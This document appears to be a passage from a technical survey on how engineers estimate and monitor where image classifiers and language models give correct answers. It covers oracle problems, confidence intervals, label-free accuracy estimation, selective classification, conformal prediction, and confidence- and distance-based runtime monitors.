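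They set the problem up as a game with endless rounds. An adversary chooses K, the set of correct statements, from a list of candidate sets. It also chooses G, the set of statements that the language model can produce. In each round the adversary reveals one statement from K, and it must eventually reveal every statement in K. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidate sets, but it cannot look up which candidate is K. Each round, it guesses whether G lies entirely inside K. It succeeds if, from some round onwards, all its guesses are correct.

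Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed if and only if some program could identify K from the same examples. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections of candidate sets make such identification possible. Few do, because a correct example never rules out a candidate set that is too large.

A simple collection shows how detection fails. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are correct or, for some n, only the first n are. The language model can produce every statement. The adversary reveals the statements in order until the detector guesses that the model does not hallucinate, which it must eventually do because all the statements may be correct. The adversary then repeats the latest statement until the detector guesses the opposite, which it must also do because there may be no more correct statements. The adversary then reveals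 the next statement and continues in the same way, so the detector's guesses never settle.

Correct examples are sometimes enough. Suppose that the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the examples revealed so far will eventually identify the true set. (Karbasi and colleagues present this collection as an impossible case, which is a slip, but their theorem does not depend on it.)

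If the adversary also reveals incorrect statements, marked as incorrect, a detector can succeed for every countable list of candidate sets. It starts by guessing that the model does not hallucinate, and changes its guess if it sees a statement that is marked incorrect and that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad outputs as well as good ones.

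Both theorems rest on strong idealisations. Every statement is either correct or incorrect, the examples contain no mistakes, the model receives no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power. The detector may take arbitrarily long to succeed, and it gets no signal when it has. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the negative result more convincing, since real conditions are harder, and they add that the result also holds for examples drawn at random. The same simplifications make the positive result less useful, because the adversary eventually labels every statement, which in effect reveals Ω. The negative result also rules out only detectors that succeed for every K and G, so a detector could still be right most of the time in practice.

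Kläs and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detectors meant to detect when a system has left its intended operating conditions. Developers have representative data from inside those conditions but none from outside. They can therefore measure a detector's false alarm rate and compare detectors with one another, but they cannot estimate how many real departures a detector will catch. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the safety calculation. The calculation can include a GPS check, because engineers can estimate its reliability separately. If half of all use outside the intended conditions happens abroad, and GPS detects 99% of that half, the check catches 49.5% of all such use.

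### Tasks with a check, and labels that arrive later

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a program factorises 8,633 as 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms the result. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. In these cases f is still needed, because the check cannot produce the answer. An engineer still cannot list all of D_f, but can find out whether any particular input is in it, which is all a runtime monitor has to do. The check covers only what its author wrote down. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended claim.

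Tests of computer code are weaker checks because they cover only some inputs and someone has to supply the expected results. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) describes supplying these results as a difficult part of testing, even when tools generate the test inputs automatically. It reviews 26 articles on using language models for this task. In 58% of them, the model writes assertions, which are conditions the program must satisfy, and in another 19% it proposes relations that should hold between several outputs.

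An image classifier's answer of "dog" contains no evidence that the picture shows a dog, and the obvious way to confirm it is to classify the picture again.

Ground truth sometimes becomes available after the prediction. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower has defaulted, and an airline could use flight records to calculate where the runway must have been in each image from a landing. Engineers can use such labels to assess f and its monitor on past inputs, but the monitor has to accept or reject each prediction before its label is available. The labels can also be one-sided, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

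People can also label images, and most ground truth for photographs comes from them. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that companies usually pay outside firms for labels and that this can be expensive. If a person could label every image as it arrived, the classifier would not be needed.

People also mislabel images, and in safety work even rare mistakes matter. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a label error rate of one in 1,000 lowers the number of missed signs allowed in 100,000 test images from 149 to 64. The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that every wrong label conceals a real failure, because people and networks often have trouble with the same images. With two wrong labels in 1,000, the label errors alone would reach the target failure probability of 0.002, so the network could not pass even if it missed no signs in the test.

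### Verifying a stated property

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network has some property on every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs, but somebody has to state the property first. If Ω were a formula, as in the toy problem with strings of bits, the property could be "f(x) equals Ω(x)". For image classifiers, the property is usually robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change f's answer. Robustness does not imply correctness, because a classifier that always answers "cat" is robust on every image.

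An engineer needs a label and an assumption to get from robustness to correctness. Suppose a verifier proves that f gives the same class to every image that differs from a labelled CIFAR-10 photograph by at most one level in each of the 3,072 values. There are up to 3^3072, or about 10^1466, such images. If f classifies the photograph correctly and such slight changes never alter the true class, all of these images are in D_f. Repeating the proof for all 60,000 labelled photographs would still cover less than one in 10^5900 of the possible images.

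Verification is also expensive. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, report that existing methods usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. They propose checking robustness while the system runs instead. Their tool, Clemont, stores each input along with the model's output. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches the stored ones for any that are close to it, and it raises an alarm if one of them received a very different output. The condition it checks for two inputs x and x′ is

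if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ

where d measures distance and engineers choose ε and δ. Clemont worked on a network with more than 350 million parameters and images with about 150,000 values, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds for each decision.

Ω does not appear in this condition, so Clemont can test it exactly on the inputs it has stored. However, the condition is less closely connected with correctness. If two nearly identical photographs of the same dog receive the answers "dog" and "truck", at least one answer is wrong, but the alarm does not show which. If the classifier answers "truck" both times, both answers are wrong and there is no alarm. An alarm can also be false if the two inputs lie on either side of a real boundary between classes and both answers are correct.

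### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers have long faced the same difficulty. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program has behaved correctly, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) addressed programs whose output testers have no practical way to check. The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

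One of the survey's examples is a program that squares its input. The rule "output = input²" is a complete oracle for it and covers infinitely many inputs. Classifiers lack such a rule, which is partly why engineers train them from examples. Some faults in ordinary programs also show up as crashes, but a classifier that mistakes a dog for a truck runs normally.

Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They say this oracle cannot be known except in trivial cases. It is a standard for judging real oracles, much as Ω and the perfect monitor are for real monitors. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A monitor is sound if it misses no errors and complete if it raises no false alarms. Only the perfect monitor, m*_f, is both, and Barr and colleagues state that test oracles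 generally cannot be both.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls a single ground truth an unreasonable assumption for software, because engineers and users may disagree about what a program should do. The paper still assumes agreement on each individual test. It adds that testers do not need a full specification, as long as they can decide whether a particular test should have passed.

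Guérin and colleagues write that it is "easy" to compute how well a monitor detects errors, while Dario and colleagues call the definition of the model scope "purely theoretical". These statements are compatible because the first refers to labelled datasets and the second to every input in X. A labelled dataset is only a partial oracle, since it supplies the correct answer for some inputs but not all. Covering every input in X would take a total oracle.

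## What data can establish about the set

The CIFAR-10 network of Guérin and colleagues gets 9,370 of its 10,000 test images right. An engineer's conclusions about other images depend on how they are assumed to relate to these labelled ones. A mild assumption is enough to estimate the probability that a new image is in D_f. Stronger assumptions let the engineer track this probability using unlabelled images, or prove that particular unlabelled images are in D_f.

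### The probability of a correct answer

The usual assumption is that the test images are independent draws from the distribution the classifier will face in use. The error rate on the test then estimates the probability that a new input falls outside D_f. If the classifier gets k of n images wrong, the estimate is p̂ = k/n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

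If a classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 images, its estimated error rate is 6.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 0.5 percentage points. If engineers repeated the test many times with fresh images and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test images. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the same photographs by a factor of 2, the network's error rate rose to about 20%. The interval applies only to unaltered photographs, so this result does not contradict it.

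Kläs and colleagues point out that software in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, so its failures are systematic. Chance affects only which inputs arrive, so a 6.3% error rate also does not mean that each image has a 6.3% chance of being misclassified.

The independence of test inputs is often doubtful. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues was wrong on 447 of 2,212 test images, an error rate of 20.2%, and the formula gives a margin of plus or minus 1.7 points. But those images show only 79 runways. In the extreme case, the detector would get all the images of a given runway right or all of them wrong. The test would then amount to 79 independent trials, and the margin would be about 9 points.

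### When a test finds no errors

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of getting n independent images right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. An engineer who finds no errors in 10,000 images can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.03%.

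Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign network misses no more than 0.2% of signs. Establishing this would take about 4,600 test images without a miss. For 95% confidence, about 1,500 would be enough.

Aviation's targets are far stricter. Valentin and colleagues give the target for large passenger aircraft as at most 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. By the same rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. If these last two hours on average, the world's fleet would need almost 40 years to fly that many hours.

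A wrong classification is not in itself a catastrophic failure condition, because the crew or another sensor may catch it, or the next image may correct it. Kläs and colleagues therefore derive a separate target for the network with methods such as fault tree analysis, which identifies the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. If an accident requires both a dangerous network error and a crew that misses it, and the crew misses one such error in 10,000, the network would be allowed one dangerous error per 100,000 flight hours. A record of 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous error would then be enough evidence. Collecting that much is feasible, but the calculation assumes that the crew's miss rate holds in the specific situations where the network fails.

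### Test images the model has already seen

The confidence interval also assumes that the test data had no influence on the model. A model that had memorised all 10,000 test images and their labels would score 100%, however badly it did on other images. Developers normally prevent this by keeping the test set out of training. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) argues that developers can no longer be sure they have kept it out when they train models on much of the internet, and asks what an evaluator can still learn from a test the model may have seen.

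Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers on the test can estimate the model's accuracy if and only if nearly all the probability lies on a fairly small number of distinct inputs. In that case the test contains most of what users will ask, so a right answer counts even if the model memorised it. A transit agency should test its chatbot on "How much is a monthly pass?" even if the question and answer appear all over the internet, because passengers will ask it. Similarly, in a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 100,000 distinct words account for nearly 99% of the total, so a developer could check a speech program on almost every word it is likely to process.

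Photographs are different because the same array of pixels almost never occurs twice, so a test set covers practically none of the distribution directly. Talwar suggests that images may fall into a manageable number of clusters, such as one for each breed of dog. But testing a few images from each cluster is informative only if the model handles the rest of the cluster the same way.

### Labelling a sample of images from use

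Engineers can avoid both old test data and a mismatch with real conditions by labelling images from the working system. If they draw 300 images at random from one week's use and find 24 errors, the estimated error rate for that week is 8%, plus or minus about 3 points. The draw has to be random. Labelling only images that users had complained about would overestimate the error rate, and labelling only predictions that a monitor had accepted would provide no information about the rejected ones. The estimate applies to the following week only if conditions stay the same.

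Unlabelled images can make such an estimate more precise. Suppose a program estimates the chance of error for each of the week's 100,000 images, and these estimates average 5.0%. On the 300 labelled images its estimates average 5.4%, but the classifier got 8.0% of them wrong, so the program underestimates the error rate by 2.6 points. Adding this correction to the overall average gives 7.6%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The labelled images correct, on average, for any bias in the program, and the better it predicts individual errors, the narrower the interval becomes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimates of this kind for a classifier's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUROC, including for cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from different distributions.

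### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Labels are expensive, so many researchers have tried to estimate accuracy on new data without labelling it. They use labelled images from the old distribution and unlabelled images from the new one. A small example shows why these images cannot be enough.

Suppose a classifier calls every animal with pointed ears a cat and every other animal a dog. In the labelled data, half the animals are cats, and 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs have pointed ears. In the new data, the share of animals with pointed ears has risen from 60% to 84%. Animals with pointed ears may have become more common while remaining as likely to be cats as before. Alternatively, there may be more cats, with 90% of cats and 30% of dogs still having pointed ears.

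| | Labelled data | New data, ears as informative as before | New data, more cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with pointed ears | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Animals that are cats | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 23% | 12% |

The error rate has either risen to 23% or fallen to 12%, and the unlabelled images are the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an engineer can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data only if their assumptions determine how likely each class is for each new input. If two labellings fit everything the engineer knows, a classifier that matches one of them will be more accurate under that labelling than under the other, and no amount of unlabelled data will show which labelling is correct. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard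 as finding the best possible classifier, much as building a perfect two-class monitor is as hard as finding Ω.

Knowledge of the task can supply the missing assumption. Talwar draws on self-correctors, which computer scientists developed to test programs. Suppose an engineer knows that the correct rule is linear, so that Ω(x + r) = Ω(x) + Ω(r). To check f(x), the engineer picks r at random and computes f(x + r) − f(r). If f is right on 90% of inputs, both terms are right at least 80% of the time, and the difference then equals Ω(x). The most common result over several values of r therefore reveals Ω(x) without a label, and comparing it with f(x) shows whether x is in D_f. No such equation relates one photograph of a cat to another, so methods for image classifiers rely on regularities observed in neural networks.

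### Counting low-confidence predictions

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled images from the old distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of those images below it equals the error rate.
3. Count the share of new images below the same threshold, and take that as the new error rate.

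If the classifier gets 630 of 10,000 labelled images wrong, and 630 of the 10,000 have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 1,800 of 10,000 new images fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method only matches the totals, so the 630 low-confidence images need not be the 630 errors, and the method can give the right error rate while being wrong about which images are outside D_f.

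The method works if the number of low-confidence predictions keeps matching the number of errors as the data change. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between its estimates and the true accuracy. The last two columns are for a simpler method, which takes the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy, and a method based on disagreement between two networks.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement |
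|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images collected again | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, images collected again or in new styles | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Handwritten digits from other sources | 3.5 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad and the new images show kinds of object absent from training, as when a network trained on some breeds of dog has to recognise others. Even the best estimates are poor here. They are off by an average of 18 points, so a network that is wrong on 40% of images might appear to be wrong on 22%.

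Garg and colleagues also examine a toy problem with a reliable feature and a misleading one that tends to accompany the right class. Their method estimates accuracy correctly if the new data differ only in how often the misleading feature accompanies the right class, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range of values shrinks. Without labels, an engineer cannot tell which change has occurred.

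### Disagreement between training runs

Two networks with the same error rate ε can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2ε. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the rate at which two training runs disagree is in practice close to ε. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training images. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two rates roughly matched even for networks that misclassified half of all images.

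They explain this by calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Take a group of photographs that 80% of training runs classify as cats and 20% as dogs. Two runs chosen at random disagree on such a photograph with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

If 80% of the photographs show cats, a randomly chosen run is also wrong 32% of the time, because the 80% of runs that answer "cat" are wrong on a fifth of the photographs and the 20% that answer "dog" are wrong on the other four fifths. If all the photographs show dogs, a random run is wrong 80% of the time, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

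Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average whenever the collection of runs is calibrated in this sense. The proof also covers new distributions if the runs are calibrated on them. In tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, the two rates were roughly equal for pre-trained networks on most pairs of training and test styles. They were not roughly equal when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

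Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. To find out whether the runs are calibrated on new data, an engineer needs labels for that data, and with labels the engineer could measure the error rate directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from the old data is risky, because Kirsch and Gal found that it gets worse as disagreement increases, even on data from the training distribution. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an engineer most needs it. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

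### Agreement on a line

Earlier research had shown that if you plot many models' accuracy on a new dataset against their accuracy on the old one, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line would give any model's new accuracy from its old one, but drawing it requires labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when the accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree do too, and the two lines nearly coincide. The agreement line can therefore stand in for the accuracy line without any new labels. It also provides a partial check on the method, because if the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either.

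Both axes use a transformation, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates give a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 93% accuracy on clear images, Φ⁻¹(0.93) is 1.476, so the right-hand side is 1.045 and the predicted accuracy in fog is 85.2%. Baek and colleagues had the labels, so they could also draw the line through the true accuracies, which gives 84.2%.

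On eight datasets where the agreement rates lay on a line, a refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two others, Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from different hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different cameras), neither the agreement rates nor the accuracies lay on a line, and the average error was about 5 points. An engineer can see without labels that the agreement rates are scattered, and can then distrust the estimate. The method needs several models, but these can be versions saved during a single training run, which give somewhat larger errors.

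The check relies on the two lines coinciding. Baek and colleagues observed this across more than 20 benchmarks but have no proof that it must happen, and the lines did not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. If a new kind of image made all the networks give the same wrong answers, their agreement would be high despite their low accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pre-trained models and lists SearchQA, a set of questions, as another case where accuracies do not fall on a line.

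### Larger tests of label-free estimates

The methods did less well on a wider range of data. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They measured only how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the correct order, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the reverse order. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, thresholded confidence scored 0.95 and the agreement method 0.99. On chest X-rays from the patient group that models handle worst, the scores were 0.05 and −0.53, so the agreement method tended to rank better models lower.

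Earlier papers had tested artificial corruptions more often than any other shift. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on particular groups of people to misplaced confidence. In one set of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training images are women, and networks trained on it tend to classify blond men, with high confidence, as not blond. A method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers.

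One response is to bring in outside knowledge. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. Its method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the confidence of the classifier under test, averages the two models' predictions, and uses the average in place of the missing label. It then applies a threshold as Garg and colleagues do. Across 18 collections of shifted images, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 8.5 for thresholded confidence and 14.9 for disagreement between two runs.

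Information from CLIP does not seem to account for all of this improvement. Treating CLIP's answers as the ground truth gave an average error of 10.3 points, worse than thresholded confidence. Replacing CLIP's output with random probabilities gave an average error of 8.1 points, slightly better than thresholded confidence. FRAP was the best method on only six of the 18 collections, and on handwritten digits it was off by 12 points, while plain average confidence was off by two.

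An accuracy estimate that is off by 6.5 points on average may be good enough to warn an operator that a classifier has got much worse, but it cannot show that a network misses fewer than 0.2% of stop signs.

### Regions where the answer is certain

All the methods so far estimate how much of the distribution lies in D_f. With a strong enough assumption about Ω, data can also prove that particular unlabelled inputs belong to D_f.

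Suppose that each input is a number between 0 and 1, and an engineer knows that the true rule is a threshold: inputs at or above some value t are positive, and those below it are negative. The engineer has two labelled examples, a negative at 0.2 and a positive at 0.7. The threshold t must then be above 0.2 and no higher than 0.7. Every rule that fits the data gives the same answer outside that gap:

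| Input | Answers of the rules that fit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or below | all negative | certainly negative |
| between 0.2 and 0.7 | some positive, some negative | unknown |
| 0.7 or above | all positive | certainly positive |

This also gives a guaranteed part of the scope. Take a classifier f that answers "positive" from 0.4 upwards. It fits both examples, so it must be right on inputs up to 0.2 and from 0.7 upwards, and these inputs are in D_f. If the true threshold is 0.5, f is wrong only between 0.4 and 0.5, so its scope covers 90% of the range. From the two examples, the engineer can be sure that f is right on only 50% of the range, and cannot tell which of the remaining inputs it gets right.

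More examples narrow the gap. With n labelled examples drawn uniformly at random from the range, the nearest example on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/n of the range away, so 1,000 examples leave about 0.2% of the range unknown.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this approach for general classes of rules. "Selective classification" is their term for classification with a reject option. They show that if the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to a known class, one can train a classifier that is always right when it answers. It answers only where all the rules in the class that fit the data agree, and otherwise abstains.

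The guarantee depends on the class being small. A large neural network can fit almost any labelling of a set of photographs. If the class contained every possible labelling, the rules that fit the data would agree only on the labelled photographs, as in the eight-photograph example. An engineer can certify more by assuming a smaller class, but nobody knows a small class of simple rules that contains the true rule for recognising cats.

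Wrong labels are another danger. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) addresses training data that an attacker may have altered, and the threshold example shows how a guarantee can still hold. Suppose there are negatives at 0.1 and 0.2 and positives at 0.7 and 0.8, and the attacker has changed at most one label. The engineer must then consider every threshold that conflicts with at most one example. These thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.8, so the answers are certain only for inputs up to 0.1 and from 0.8 upward. The guarantee covers fewer inputs than it would with trusted labels, and it fails if the attacker changed two labels.

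### When no rule in the class is right

The most serious problem arises if the true rule is not in the class. Suppose inputs are positive only from 0.5 to 0.9. Every threshold rule that fits the examples at 0.2 and 0.7 labels 0.95 positive, so that label seems certain, but it is wrong. The two examples do not reveal the mistake. A later negative example at 0.95 would show that the assumption was false, because no threshold rule would fit all the data, but it would not show where f is right.

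El-Yaniv and Wiener addressed this case in a later paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Their method keeps every rule that does nearly as well on the data as the best one, instead of only those that fit perfectly, and answers only where these rules agree. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting classifier matches the best rule in the class on every input it accepts, and that the share of inputs it rejects shrinks as the data grow. The method requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on the data, which is often computationally infeasible.

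A classifier can match the best rule in the class and still be wrong on some inputs. If the inputs in the example are spread evenly, the best threshold is 0.5, and a classifier that uses it will wrongly label the 10% of inputs above 0.9 as positive.

### Guaranteeing an error rate among accepted predictions

Engineers need no assumptions about the true rule if they settle for a guarantee about groups of inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) take a trained network and a target error rate, then reject enough predictions that the rest meet the target with high probability. On ImageNet, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while accepting almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five, a looser standard than f(x) = Ω(x).

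Such a guarantee comes from the same statistics as a confidence interval. Suppose an engineer sets a confidence threshold, and 6,000 of the network's predictions on 10,000 fresh labelled images pass it. If 85 of the accepted predictions are wrong, the observed error rate is 1.4%, and the 99.9% upper bound on the true rate is just under 2%. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same images and keeps the best needs a stricter bound for each, because with enough thresholds, one will do well by luck.

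The method works for any network and any confidence score. With a poor score, the system has to reject more predictions to reach the target, and it may not reach it at all. The labelled images have to come from the same distribution as the images the system will classify.

The guarantee bounds an average and does not certify any single input. Up to 120 of 6,000 accepted predictions could be wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The errors could also be concentrated in one kind of input. If 2% of the accepted images were stop signs at night, and the network was wrong about all of them and right about everything else, it would still meet the target.

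### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It requires a score for how badly a class fits an input, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives that class. An engineer computes this score for the true class of each of n labelled images, called calibration images. To reach a coverage of 1 − α, the engineer takes the score at position

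⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in increasing order, where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new image contains every class that scores no higher than this.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives a new image 55% for cat, 40% for dog and 5% for frog, the set is {cat, dog}.

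The guarantee holds because the score of the new image's true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration scores. It therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the network is. The new image must be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if conditions change between calibration and use.

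The 90% is again an average over images. If the sets contain the true class for 95% of easy images and 70% of hard ones, and a fifth of the images are hard, the overall coverage is 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the predictions whose sets contain a single class, so an engineer who accepts only those predictions can't rely on it. If half the sets contain one class and 84% of them include the true class, while 96% of the other sets do, the overall coverage is still 90%. The engineer needs a bound like that of Geifman and El-Yaniv for the error rate of accepted predictions.

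Researchers have extended conformal prediction to cases where calibration labels are missing or out of date. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) replaces each missing label with an unfavourable one chosen from the labels that score close to the model's own answer. Unlike the original method's guarantee, this one depends on how accurate the model is.

*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) keeps collecting labels instead. It assigns types to biological cells that arrive in batches and sends a random sample of each batch to experts. The paper proves that coverage approaches its target in the long run for each cell type, no matter how the data drift or how poor the scoring model is. This works because random sampling makes the reviewed cells representative of their batch. The guarantee covers the whole stream, including unreviewed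 cells, but does not identify which of those are mislabeled.

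## How runtime monitors approximate the set

Error bounds and conformal sets hold for groups of predictions, but a runtime monitor has to accept or reject each prediction as it arrives. Most monitors do this by comparing the new input with inputs whose labels the engineer already has. The usual procedure, including a refinement in step 2 that Guérin and colleagues recommend, is:

1. Run the trained classifier f on labelled data, usually its own training data.
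2. Keep the inputs that f classifies correctly.
3. Summarise what f computes for those inputs, for example by averaging its internal values for each class.
4. Give each new input x a score s(x) for how well it fits the summary.
5. Accept the prediction if s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and reject it otherwise.

The monitor in effect replaces D_f with the set

{x in X : s(x) ≥ τ}

Engineers can check whether an input belongs to this set while the system runs, because Ω does not appear in it.

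Most scores use the network's internal values. For an image x, the second-to-last layer of an image classifier outputs a list of numbers φ(x), called features. ResNet-34 has 512 features, and ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Any such monitor assumes that errors can be detected from the values it uses. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog produce exactly the same features. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, but any score computed from the features or logits is also the same for both. Real photographs rarely produce identical features, but the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks produced features close to those of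 cats. A monitor that uses other information, such as the previous video frame, might still distinguish the two photographs.

### Confidence scores

The simplest score skips the summary and uses the classifier's own probabilities. If z_k is the logit of class k, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for detecting both errors and OOD inputs. It works because wrong predictions tend to have a lower MSP than right ones, but the MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 80% on the images it got wrong, and a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% on random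 noise.

The softmax function exponentiates the logits, which turns small differences between them into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 5 gives 99%. A monitor can still use the MSP if errors score lower than correct predictions, but it misses an error when the network gives a wrong class a much higher logit than the others.

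Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses the overall size of the logits. The energy of an input, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and the monitor rejects inputs whose negative energy, −E(x), is low. The two scores are related by

log MSP(x) = z_max + E(x)

where z_max is the highest logit. Adding 5 to every logit raises the negative energy by 5 but leaves the MSP unchanged. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN have almost the same MSP, 1.00 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score therefore separates the familiar image from the unfamiliar one much more clearly.

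It was not designed to detect errors, and a calculation with three classes shows how it can miss them.

| Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5.02 |
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.98 | 10.02 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10.69 |

In the last row, the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probability, so its answer is little better than a random pick between them. This row has the lowest MSP of the three, but its energy score indicates the most trust.

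### Distance from the training features

Other monitors measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

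M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix C⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input 4 units from the class mean in only the first feature has a squared distance of (4/2)² = 4, but one 4 units away in only the second has a squared distance of (4/1)² = 16. The full method of Lee and colleagues also makes a small change to each image before scoring it and combines scores from several layers.

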